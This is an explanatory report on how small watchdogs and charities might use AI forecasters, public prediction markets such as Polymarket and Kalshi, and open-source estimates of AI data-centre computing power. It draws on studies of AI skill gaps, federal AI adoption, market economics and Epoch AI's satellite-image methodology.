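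Stronger and weaker owners asked about similar things, received similar suggestions and were about equally likely to change something. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions, so the result depended on which ones they picked. Otis and colleagues found that weaker owners tended to choose generic ideas such as cutting prices and buying advertisements, which can lose money in the wrong business. Stronger owners chose changes that suited their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a popular new car-wash detergent.

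### What happened with newer models

The best recent evidence that AI narrows skill gaps comes from an online experiment in Argentina. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) tested 1,174 adults in late 2025. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply explaining the cause and proposing a solution. Some participants, chosen at random, had an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1.

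Without AI, people with more education outperformed those with less by 0.548 standard deviations. With AI, both groups did better and the gap shrank by three-quarters, to 0.139. When the researchers then took the assistant away and asked about the cause of the problem, the less educated people who had used AI still did slightly better than those who hadn't. The more educated AI users remained ahead of them, and the chat logs show that they had written more detailed prompts and organised their work with the assistant better.

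The second recent experiment is more relevant to forecasting but much less reliable. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, to forecast live Polymarket questions in teams of three. Some teams had no AI. The others used one of four models, from small open ones to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, Ming sorted the AI users into three groups by how they had worked. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so answering 50% every time scores 25.

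| Forecaster | People | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |

The 42 AI users scored about 13.5 on average, only slightly better than people without AI and much worse than the AI by itself. Those who used the AI to check a guess they had already made did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. The ability to see things from other people's perspective correlated modestly with doing well with AI, but general intelligence didn't predict who did well.

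These numbers may be unreliable for several reasons. Nine people in three-person teams could be as few as three teams, and teammates influence one another. The people who mostly copied the AI scored 10.4, which is hard to explain when the worst of the four models scored 7.1. Ming also writes that the best group matched or beat the market, but its average was slightly worse than the market's. The study didn't fix when people made their forecasts relative to the market price, so the comparison with the market is itself uncertain. Ming calls the work a pilot and is preparing a larger replication.

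The newer studies don't settle the disagreement. The review by Cruces and colleagues includes studies in which AI mainly helped weaker customer-support agents and management consultants, but also a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers gained and beginners gained little or nothing. Stronger participants also gained more at a university debating competition.

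A likely reason for the difference is how much of the necessary information the AI has. In Argentina, the answer was in the documents, and the task took about 20 minutes and required only a well-written reply. In Kenya, the owner had to know things about the business that weren't in the chat, and a bad choice lost money. Forecasting from public evidence is more like the Argentine task, so AI should help weak forecasters a great deal, but deciding what a charity should do about the forecast is more like running the Kenyan business.

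A charity without a skilled forecaster might therefore do best to accept the AI's number by default and require a written reason from anyone who wants to change it. The decision itself needs more human effort. The AI could encourage this by asking questions and withholding its own answer. Ming tried this with 30 people. A larger share of them reasoned back and forth with the model, but those who would otherwise have copied its answer did no better than people without AI. Almost everyone disliked the tool, rating it about 1 or 2 out of 10.

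The skills needed may also be changing. *Programming Prescience* (2026), a study of competitors in an AI forecasting tournament, suggests that building and evaluating bots could become a significant human job. This would suit some small organisations, since hobbyists already build bots that rival those of well-funded startups. But tournament organisers give hobbyists well-made questions, and the hobbyists don't have to act on the answers.

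### Is the US government falling behind?

In April 2025, Vaintrob argued that the US government was adopting AI more slowly than the private sector and that the gap would probably grow. Private-sector job adverts were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI. In surveys, public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts, so the civilian agencies that would regulate AI were further behind than the government as a whole.

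She gave two main reasons to expect a wider gap. First, agencies have trouble hiring technical staff, buying software and connecting old computer systems, and these problems will not go away on their own. Second, if AI progress accelerates, an agency that stays the same length of time behind will fall further behind in ability, just as users of open models would.

Her first remedy is for agencies to hire technical staff faster and pay them salaries closer to those of private companies. She also wants agencies to buy products faster, for example by accepting one another's product approvals. She would give priority to some agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests AI systems, and the bureau that enforces export controls, which could use AI to forecast supply chain disruptions. In case agencies stay slow until a crisis and then automate in a hurry, she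 recommends having teams of outside experts ready to join them at short notice. If the government never catches up, independent auditors or institutions in other countries might have to do some of its work.

Federal hiring for AI skills has since fallen. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted 318 federal job adverts that mentioned AI skills in 2024, about 8% of all technical adverts. From the start of 2025 to March 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Job cuts in early 2025 may also have removed some recent AI hires, because employees on probation are easier to dismiss.

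Adoption nevertheless sped up. In the lists of AI uses that each agency has to publish, agencies reported 710 uses in 2023, about 2,100 in 2024 and more than 3,600 in 2025. The Brookings study relies mainly on these lists and also draws on job adverts, policy documents and 11 interviews with current and former employees of eight agencies.

The two accounts are compatible. Vaintrob compared the government with private companies, which may have moved even faster, while the Brookings count covers only the government. The count also has serious weaknesses. Some of the growth came from clearer reporting rules, and some agencies listed ordinary statistics software as AI. The Defense Department and some intelligence agencies don't have to report, so the count leaves out the department with most of the AI contracts. Of the uses whose status agencies reported, nearly 60% were still at the pilot stage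 or earlier.

Other rules slow down agencies that want to act on a tool's output. Agencies start planning a budget 18 months before the financial year begins. At the tournament rate of 0.9 points a month, forecasting models would improve by about 16 points in that time, more than the best scaffolds added in 2025. An agency can avoid part of this delay by buying a subscription that always includes the latest model, but it still has to guess 18 months ahead how much it will need. Getting approval to survey the public about a new tool can take another six to nine months.

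Several technologists who had turned a pilot into a working system told Brookings that a supervisor had explicitly given them room to experiment. Without such support, even talented staff may choose safer, more conventional approaches.

### Are small organisations quicker?

The federal figures seem to show that large organisations adopt AI sooner than small ones, even though small ones have fewer committees, old systems and secrets that might delay them.

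| Agency size | Agencies reporting in 2025 | AI uses per agency, 2024 | AI uses per agency, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (more than 15,000 staff) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize (1,000 to 14,999 staff) | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000 staff) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

Large agencies nearly doubled their average number of AI uses in a year, while small ones added about one each. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all uses. Brookings attributes part of the difference to the agencies' missions, and thinks small agencies may also lack the staff and money to experiment.

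Counting AI uses per agency exaggerates the lead of large agencies. An agency with 500 staff and five AI uses has ten uses per thousand staff, while one with 100,000 staff and 211 uses has only about two. Uses per thousand staff is also a flawed measure, because a chatbot that serves 100,000 people counts as one use, just like one that serves 50, so the federal lists can't show which agencies' staff use AI more.

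They are also a poor test of the idea, because small agencies have to follow many of the same security and purchasing rules as large ones, with fewer people to do the paperwork. A charity doesn't have to follow these rules, so its director can start using a forecasting tool the same day they read about it.

The Kenyan experiment is a better test of what happens when nothing slows adoption. The owners got the adviser free on an app that nearly everyone in Kenya already used, and could act on its advice the same day without asking anyone. The weaker businesses lost money. Someone with the experience to reject the generic advice might have helped them, but procurement rules wouldn't have. Small hedge funds likewise gained less from AI than large ones.

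Speed still has value when there is little time to act and the choice is simple. The charity in the first example could respond to the amendment within a day if its director had the authority, while a regulator might need weeks of legal review to send the same letter. The charity's advantage is that it can act early on clear answers, and it loses this advantage if it copies the procedures of a much larger body.

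### Staff, money and shared contracts

The watchdog with 500 weekly questions would need a full-time employee just to read the answers. Many adverts for technical US federal jobs start at a grade that pays around $100,000 a year, nearly three times the $36,400 that the forecasts would cost. Halving the price of AI would save the watchdog about $18,000 a year, which wouldn't cover the salary of someone to read the answers.

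A government fund for modernising technology awarded $10 million to the AI Safety Institute in the US Commerce Department, according to Brookings. If spent only on salaries, that would pay 100 people $100,000 each for a year, or about 53 people $190,000 each, roughly the top of the federal scale for such jobs. The pledges for OpenAI's Stargate project average $125 billion a year, or 12,500 times as much. This comparison exaggerates the gap in some ways, since the award was only one grant to the institute, and Stargate pays for data centres that serve customers. An overseer also doesn't need to match the spending of the companies it oversees, but it does need enough skilled people to tell when a company's claim is wrong, and it has to recruit them from the same small group of experts as the companies.

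Shared purchasing is one way to help small agencies. Through its OneGov programme, the US government negotiates software prices centrally so that agencies don't each have to. Its USAi service gives agencies a common platform for trying out AI. Both should matter most to an agency with a few hundred employees, which has little bargaining power and may have no one who understands AI contracts.

A discount doesn't solve the staff problem, though. The government also offers free AI training, but Brookings reports that employees have little incentive to take it on top of their work. It recommends setting aside time for training and rewarding it in performance reviews. A charity could give one employee a day a week to learn the tools, which would cost about $20,000 a year at a salary of $100,000.

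### Relying on the companies under supervision

Critics of faster adoption worry that depending on AI will make it harder for governments to regulate it. If officials use a company's model every day, a rule restricting it will also disrupt their work. Government purchases also add to the revenue of the companies racing to develop AI. Some critics doubt that better tools would help at all, because they think governments have the competence to regulate AI companies but lack the will.

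Vaintrob takes the first worry seriously, warning that suppliers could use their position to escape oversight or influence policy, and that Microsoft may already have this kind of power over the US government. But she thinks a government without AI skills would be even more vulnerable, because it couldn't judge what it was buying or switch to another product. She suggests separating the officials who buy AI from those who regulate it. She would also prefer agencies to start early, while they can still choose among several suppliers.

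Vaintrob's argument is convincing only if adoption builds skills inside the government, and the evidence for that is mixed. Where agencies said who had developed their AI systems, contractors had worked on 72% of those in full use and about half of those not yet in use. This could mean that agencies are now building more for themselves, which would support her argument, or that they can make a prototype but need a contractor to finish it, which would support her critics.

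The objection about political will is harder to answer with data. A legislature that doesn't want to regulate AI won't change its mind because an agency has bought a forecasting tool. But a government that does decide to act, perhaps after an accident, will need people who already know how to use the tools, because it can't train them in a week.

Government action can also cut an organisation off from a supplier it depends on. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first US company to receive that label from it, after a dispute about surveillance and autonomous uses of AI in war. An office that had built its work around a single company's model could lose access over a dispute it had no part in. The cheapest protection is to keep questions, forecasts and background notes in the organisation's own files, and to run some of the questions through a second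 company's model or an open one. A six-person charity that does this could change suppliers in an afternoon.

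## Public forecasting platforms and prediction markets

If Metaculus, Polymarket or Kalshi has already published a forecast, a six-person charity can use it for free. Volunteers give their time to produce these forecasts, and sponsors and losing gamblers fund them. These forecasts work well for elections, wars and football, but much less well for the questions an AI regulator most needs to answer.

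### How many opinions become one number

Suppose ten people forecast whether a bill will pass. Nine say 50%, and the tenth, who has spent a week reading the drafts, says 80%. A platform that publishes the median will show 50%, and one that publishes the mean will show 53%, unless it gives extra weight to people with good records. In a market, the tenth person will buy at any price below 80 cents. If that person has much more money than the others, the price will end up close to 80 cents. A market gives most weight to whoever stakes the most, which improves the forecast only if the people with large stakes are usually right.

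Crane and Strumpf (2026) tested this on the 2024 US election in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, using data supplied by Kalshi. Kalshi's election traders were 86% male, and half were under 30. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home areas. Kalshi's price favoured Donald Trump, who won.

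In the national race, the four markets without tight betting limits had Brier scores of 0.166 to 0.185, compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for three models built on polls. A constant forecast of 59% for Trump would have scored 0.168, and the models did about as well as a constant 50%. The markets therefore did better only because they leaned somewhat further towards the winner of a single election. State results tend to move together, so the markets' success in the battleground states adds less evidence than it seems to.

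PredictIt, an exchange that capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219, worse than the other markets. Crane and Strumpf argue that such a cap prevents profit-seeking traders from setting the price. If they are right, a rule that makes a market fairer to small traders can also make its forecasts less accurate.

| Source | What is free | Who pays | Who chooses the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
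| Metaculus | Combined forecasts and comments | Grants and clients | Staff, clients and users |
| Good Judgment Open | Combined forecasts | The company Good Judgment and sponsors | Staff and sponsors |
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Combined forecasts | RAND and its sponsors | Staff, with policymakers in mind |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Survey results and reports | Grants | Researchers |
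| Polymarket | Live prices | Traders | Staff |
| Kalshi | Live prices | Traders | Staff, within US rules |

Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute test AI forecasters against people, while Good Judgment sells human forecasts. On Polymarket and Kalshi, traders are the main users of AI, and some of them are professional firms with automated systems and large datasets.

### Why a price can't reveal everything

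Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) showed that a price can't fully reveal information that costs money to obtain. If it did, nobody would pay for research, because anyone could infer the results from the price. But if nobody did research, the price would reveal nothing, and the first person to do some would profit. The market can reach equilibrium only when the price reveals just part of what informed traders know, leaving them enough profit to cover their research costs.

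In their model, an asset's return has two parts, θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price. A high price might mean that informed traders have good news, or just that little of the asset is for sale, and the uninformed can't tell which. More traders pay for research until it no longer leaves them better off than the uninformed. The share of the informed traders' knowledge that the price then reveals is

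ρ² = 1 − (exp(2ac) − 1)/n,

where a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε.

Suppose research can explain half of the variation in the return (n = 1) and ac is 0.2. The price then reveals 51% of what informed traders know. If the cost of research falls to a quarter of its original level, the price reveals 89%, and if it falls to a fortieth, 99%. By this logic, cheap AI research should greatly improve the forecasts that everyone can read for free.

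In the model, the amount of random trading doesn't affect how informative the price is. More random trading adds noise, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders become informed, and the two effects cancel out exactly. Careless betting therefore needn't make a price less informative, as long as it attracts traders who correct the errors.

This correction depends on whether a trader's expected profit covers the cost of research. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and $500 of research would show that its true chance of paying out is 70%. Each contract then brings an expected profit of 10 cents, so a trader must buy 5,000 to cover the research. If only 1,000 are for sale near that price, the research would lose $400 and nobody would do it. An equally good AI forecast costing $8 would pay for itself after 80 contracts.

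*ForesightFlow* (2026) applies the same theory to prediction markets and concludes from cases of leaked information that prices don't yet include everything insiders know. A company that can forecast its own next release will therefore usually know more about it than people who can only read the market, though the gap shrinks whenever someone with good information places a bet.

### Who pays for the price

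According to Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026), monthly trading on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket rose from $0.8 billion in July 2024 to $53 billion in July 2026, and was still $47 billion in August. Sports accounted for about four-fifths of the trading in June and July, when the football World Cup took place.

Dagens PS's *70 procent förlorar pengar på trenden* describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of 1.6 million Polymarket accounts, which found that more than 70% had lost money. Typical losses were between $1 and $100, but the 10% of users with the largest losses lost about $4,000 on average. 0.1% of accounts made 67% of the profits, nearly $500 million.

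Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. In an interview for Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026), three of the researchers said about 40% of users made money, though estimates of the share who lost money vary. The winners tended to name a price and wait for someone to accept it, while the losers took the price on offer.

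In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram says that he and his colleagues studied 1.7 million accounts and found that about 3% of them made steady profits and were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. The majority's trades didn't improve accuracy, but their losses funded the minority's profits. This closely resembles what Grossman and Stiglitz described.

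Skill and luck are hard to separate. The Jerusalem Post reports that 44% of the accounts researchers classed as skilled in one sample were still skilled in another, compared with about 10% in a similar test of mutual funds. But only 12% of the biggest winners beat simulations in which chance decided the outcome of each bet. Akey and colleagues found that traders' performance persisted only modestly from month to month, and warn that even this may reflect which traders stayed in the sample.

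None of these figures shows that the winners were rich to begin with. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi*, says Kalshi courts hedge funds and quantitative trading firms as market makers, traders who constantly offer to buy and sell. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) argues that most participants end up trading against professionals. Pravda.ru's *Prediction Market Data Shows Top 1% of Traders Captured 91% of Midterm Election Profits* reports New York City Council figures that put institutional traders' winnings on Kalshi at $210 million between January and 11 August. A Kalshi spokesperson replied that this category included individuals and two-person teams who trade through a company for tax or business reasons.

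A watchdog would do best to read prediction market prices without trading. Its staff would probably lose money trading against specialists, but the specialists can't stop them from reading the prices.

### Insiders

Some traders have inside information and don't need research. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* listed several suspected cases in January 2026. Twelve hours before the announcement of the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize, a large bet moved the winner's price on Polymarket from 4% to 73%. The trader made about $70,000, perhaps by finding a draft announcement on the prize's website. Another account got 22 of 23 questions about Google searches right and made $1 million. Someone also bet $32,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, just before US forces captured him.

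In April 2026, US authorities charged a member of the military with using classified information to place a series of bets on Maduro's capture, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets*. The collective, which uses data to investigate corruption, also examined all of Polymarket's settled markets. It reports in its policy brief (2026) that longshot bets in military markets won 52% of the time, though longshots by definition should usually lose.

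This high success rate is suspicious but doesn't prove insider trading, because a skilled analyst could sometimes predict an attack from public evidence such as flight records. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading probably didn't explain their profits. Both findings can be true, because a soldier with one secret can win a single long-odds bet even if the largest profits come from thousands of ordinary trades.

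Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only read the price, since it makes the price more accurate. In AI policy, an employee who bet on an unannounced model's release date would reveal something the company had kept from regulators. But regulators could seldom do much with the information if it arrived only 12 hours before the public announcement, as in the Nobel case. Losing too often to insiders may also drive away the traders whose money pays for everyone else's research.

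Worse, traders may tamper with the evidence used to settle a contract. One Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad depended on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group. Hours before the contract settled, the map falsely showed the town under Russian control. The institute said the change was unapproved and dismissed a staff member. If a market on AI accidents used a small watchdog's incident database to settle contracts, the watchdog would have to protect its records from people with money at stake.

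### Would AI traders improve the price?

The founder who runs the forecasting start-up Preseen said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi. Astral Codex Ten reported this in July 2026, but the claim is unverified because the article shows no trading records or audit. The money would have had to grow about 57,000-fold in seven months, or nearly fivefold every month.

Luck alone could turn $35 into $2 million, but only rarely. If people staked everything on one fair bet after another, about one in 57,000 would succeed. That would be about 30 of 1.7 million accounts, and winners are the people most likely to talk to a journalist. But few people gamble like that, and Preseen's strong results in forecasting tournaments make skill more plausible.

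Astral Codex Ten suggests that an AI could have an advantage over human forecasters in prediction markets without superhuman foresight. A good human forecaster may need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out the right odds, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can repeat this process in hundreds of markets a week.

AI traders can also lose money. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) tested trading programs on past market data with realistic costs, and an agent using GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, lost more than an agent that traded at random. The random agent did better mainly because it traded less. This shows little about the best AI traders of 2026, but a small organisation that let a cheap chatbot trade for it could easily lose its money.

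If AI traders do profit by correcting wrong prices, people who read those prices benefit too. Evidence from stock markets is mostly encouraging. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reviews studies in which automated trading made it easier to buy and sell and brought prices closer to the right level. But one study in the review found that automated trading could also reduce original research. If a fast program copies a researcher's trades within seconds, the researcher earns less and may stop doing the research.

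Grossman and Stiglitz also expected little trading when information is so cheap that nearly everyone has it, because traders then agree about the odds. Sports markets will keep attracting fans who bet for fun, so AI traders will have someone to win money from. A market on an obscure AI regulation has no such bettors, so AI traders may ignore it even if a forecast costs only $8.

### The questions that markets leave out

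Most prediction markets attract little trading. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of Polymarket's 764,000 events accounted for 64% of its trading volume. Markets on wars, bank failures and similar dangers attract more trading than most. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counted 2,821 of them on Kalshi and Polymarket, with a total volume of $3.8 billion. But the median volume was only $82,000, so a few very large markets account for most of the money.

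Markets with little trading are less reliable. In 2024 Kalshi listed 24 contracts on House of Representatives districts six days before the election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total. Their Brier score was 0.241, worse than the 0.192 for FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites an experiment on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, in which randomly placed trades shifted prices for weeks. The effect was greater in markets with fewer traders.

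This makes thin markets easier to manipulate. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that past attempts to push prices had only brief effects because other traders corrected them. But traders will only do this if they have a reason to trade. In a market with few traders, a company that wanted a safety bill to look doomed might be able to keep the bill's price low for weeks, at far less cost than a lobbying campaign.

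Very long-run questions have a different problem. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster by 2036 costs 60 cents and its true chance of paying out is 70%. A trader who buys it can expect to earn 17% over ten years, or about 1.6% a year. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, a savings account may well pay more, so even a trader who is sure the price is wrong has little reason to correct it.

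Free platforms can cover more of these questions, since their users don't tie up money. But volunteers have limited time, and a question on a technical standard for AI audits may attract only a handful.

Even a busy market may settle on terms that differ from the question in its title. On Kalshi, a staff member decides the outcome. Polymarket relies on holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote on the outcome and can lose their coins if they vote with the minority. One Polymarket contract covered whether the United States would invade Venezuela and defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". US forces bombed the country and seized its president, but the contract settled as "no", so its price would have misled anyone who read it as the chance of a US attack.

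AI policy will produce similar disputes. A contract on whether the US government would "ban" Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 might have resolved yes or no, because the order covered only foreign nationals.

### A regulator's question that a market can't answer

Suppose a regulator asks whether a licensing law would make a serious AI accident less likely. No market can settle this question as written, because the law will either pass or fail, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. The usual substitute is a pair of conditional markets, one for the chance of an accident in the next two years if the law passes and one for the chance if it fails. The exchange refunds all bets in the market whose condition isn't met.

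The prices can still mislead if, for example, AI development could be either calm or alarming in the months before the vote, and alarming developments would make legislators more likely to pass the law.

| | Calm | Alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 75% | 25% |
| Chance that the law passes | 20% | 80% |
| Accident risk with the law | 5% | 20% |
| Accident risk without the law | 10% | 40% |

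The law halves the risk in both situations. But when it passes, the situation is more often alarming than calm, so the first market should show

(0.75 × 0.20 × 5% + 0.25 × 0.80 × 20%) / 0.35 ≈ 14%,

where 0.35 is the overall chance that the law passes. The same calculation for the second market gives about 12%. Both prices are perfectly accurate, and together they make a law that halves the risk look slightly harmful.

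Astral Codex Ten suggests getting round this by adding two more markets that predict the prices of the first two on the day before the vote. By then everyone will know whether the situation is calm or alarming. If it is calm, the prices will be 5% with the law and 10% without it. If it is alarming, they will be 20% and 40%. Today's expected values are 8.75% with the law and 17.5% without it, which gives the right answer.

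The method fails if legislators know something that traders don't, such as the contents of a secret briefing. It also needs four actively traded markets on a subject that may not attract enough trading for even one. An AI forecaster is simpler because the regulator can ask it directly what effect the law would have. FutureSearch added this kind of causal forecast after reading a draft of Astral Codex Ten's article. But nobody can score such an answer afterwards, so the only reason to trust it is a good record on ordinary questions.

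Markets can give a regulator limited information about the effects of a decision. When the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company's predicted stock-market value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered within days, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday: Groundhog Day*. An official could reasonably conclude that investors expected little lasting damage to the company, but could not tell from the price whether the label had made anyone safer.

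### Have public forecasts changed any decisions?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a regulator or watchdog changing a decision because of a public forecast. Some may have done so quietly, since officials rarely explain their decisions in such detail, but supporters of forecasting would have good reason to publicise a clear example if they knew of one.

Astral Codex Ten, which has promoted prediction markets for years, has expressed disappointment in them. In January 2026, Polymarket put the chance that Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month at 20%, on a question with about $6 million in bets. News reports on the protests didn't mention the figure, although their readers would have wanted to know whether the protests were likely to succeed. The blog could only speculate that some diplomat might have adjusted a plan slightly in response.

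Governments have at least shown interest. US intelligence agencies paid for early experiments in crowd forecasting, and the RAND initiative was set up with policymakers in mind. But the clearest beneficiaries so far are commercial. Asterisk reports that during the 2026 Iran war they were energy traders and shipping companies, whose decisions depend directly on whether fighting will spread. Google DeepMind has used superforecasters to predict risks from one of its models, but it commissions its own forecasts and so doesn't depend on free ones.

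One reason may be that public questions rarely match the decisions people have to make. The regulator in the inspection example needed to know which sites had a risk above 10%. Even an accurate market on whether any AI accident will happen this year can't help with that. Many price movements also don't cross an official's threshold for acting, so they don't change the decision.

### Public forecasts written by AI

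Markets and platforms use competition to give people a reason to take part. AI forecasters don't need prizes, so a public service could work more like a research institute. It would divide a hard question into parts, assign an agent to each, and keep the findings for later questions. It could also publish its sources and reasoning, which traders often prefer to hide from their rivals. A lawmaker who doubts a forecast could then check the step that seems wrong.

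Forecasting the watchdog's 500 weekly questions would cost $136,400 a year, including one employee to check the answers, if running costs matched those of the bot tournaments. Twenty watchdogs sharing the bill would pay $6,820 each. Everyone else could then read the forecasts at almost no extra cost. That would make them hard for a private company to sell, and it makes grants or public money the most natural source of funds.

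Funders could influence the service by choosing its questions, even if they never altered the answers. AI companies would be especially awkward sponsors for forecasts about AI regulation. The service would probably still use their models, so it would make sense to use several companies' models and at least one open model, and to publish the code.

Astral Codex Ten expects prediction markets to survive as a way to judge which AI forecasters to trust. If two AIs disagree about a president's performance, it argues, the one that wins money from other AIs deserves more trust. The blog imagines hundreds of agents betting on each question, including questions from ordinary people. Because nobody bets on obscure regulations for fun, a sponsor would have to fund the agents' winnings on such questions.

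An automated market maker can do this at a limited cost. It is a program that always offers to buy and sell, and it raises or lowers its price after each trade. Under a common design, the logarithmic market scoring rule, a sponsor who opens a yes-or-no question at 50% can lose at most

b × ln 2,

where b sets how much money it takes to move the price. If b is $1,000, the maximum loss is $693 per question, or about $347,000 for 500 questions. The sponsor pays more when traders add more information. If they move the price to 80% and that is the true probability, the average cost is $193. No human expert would spend a week on a question for a share of $193, but that sum would pay for 24 AI forecasts at $8 each.

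## Open-source intelligence and the price of data

A forecast of when an AI company will train its next big model depends on how much computing power the company has now. Companies seldom publish that figure, so outsiders estimate it from other evidence. Some of this evidence, such as building permits, is free, but high-resolution satellite images cost money, and their owners can stop supplying them.

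### How to measure a data centre from outside

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps a free database of large AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains how researchers get from a news story to an estimate of a data centre's computing power.

The researchers start by finding the data centre. For example, they learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building data centres in Mississippi. They searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land, found large buildings on it, and matched them to an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse, so they look for cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Older images show when builders cleared the land and put the roofs on.

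Permits provide some information that the images can't. A data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and the permit lists their number and capacity. Applications can also include blueprints and the owner's name. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power use, though less reliably at the largest AI sites.

The researchers then estimate power from cooling. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a site's cooling capacity shows roughly how much power its computers can use. Epoch used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from features such as the number and size of its fans. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water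 flow listed in a permit for the building, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 211.7 MW.

Some of that cooling is for lights and power supplies, so Epoch makes a correction:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

where IT power is the power available to the computers. Epoch usually assumes that a Google site's total power capacity is 1.2 times its IT power, and that its cooling capacity lies between the two. The Omaha building's IT power should therefore be between about 175 and 210 MW.

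The last step converts power into chips:

number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overheads).

Including the rest of the server and the equipment around it, the power needed per chip is often 1.74 times what the chip itself draws. At that ratio, a building with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 57,000 chips that draw 1,000 watts each. If each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, the building would have as much computing power as about 144,000 H100s.

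### How wrong the estimates can be

| Step | Main evidence | Cost of the evidence | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding sites | News, company statements, satellite images | Mostly free | Smaller or obscure sites go unnoticed |
| Dating construction | Sentinel-2 satellite images | Free | Low resolution |
| Estimating power | Sharp images, permits | Images bought, permits free | Wrong type or size of cooling unit |
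| Estimating computing power | Chip ownership estimates, data sheets | Free | Wrong guess about the chips |
| Identifying the user | Company statements | Free | Rental deals are often secret |

Epoch expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure will usually be between 71 and 140 MW. Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. But they had used the same figures to adjust the model, so it will probably be somewhat less accurate at a new site.

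They therefore compare as many sources as they can. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of total power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. For Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch's researchers used their formula for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. That error was big enough to notice, but a 30% overestimate could easily have ended up in the database.

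The researchers often have to guess the type of chip from estimates of what the owner has bought, and this guess can matter more than the estimate of electricity use. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the Omaha site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 MW. Epoch projects that by the third quarter of 2028 it will have the computing power of 904,000 H100s and use 395 MW. Electricity use would rise by two-thirds and computing power by a factor of 4.5, presumably because newer chips do much more with each watt. Someone who measured the electricity correctly but assumed the wrong generation of chips could therefore get the site's computing power wrong several-fold.

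The method also misses a lot. Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, though each can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 78%. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site in China.

### One buyer and many readers

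Epoch buys high-resolution satellite images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus, and sometimes commissions new ones. It also uses drone footage. Its methodology doesn't give a total cost, but the researchers' time is probably a large part of the total.

Other groups don't have to pay these costs again. When the database launched in November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) released everything for free, including the satellite images it had commissioned. A watchdog with no budget for images can check Epoch's count of cooling units against the same ones Epoch used.

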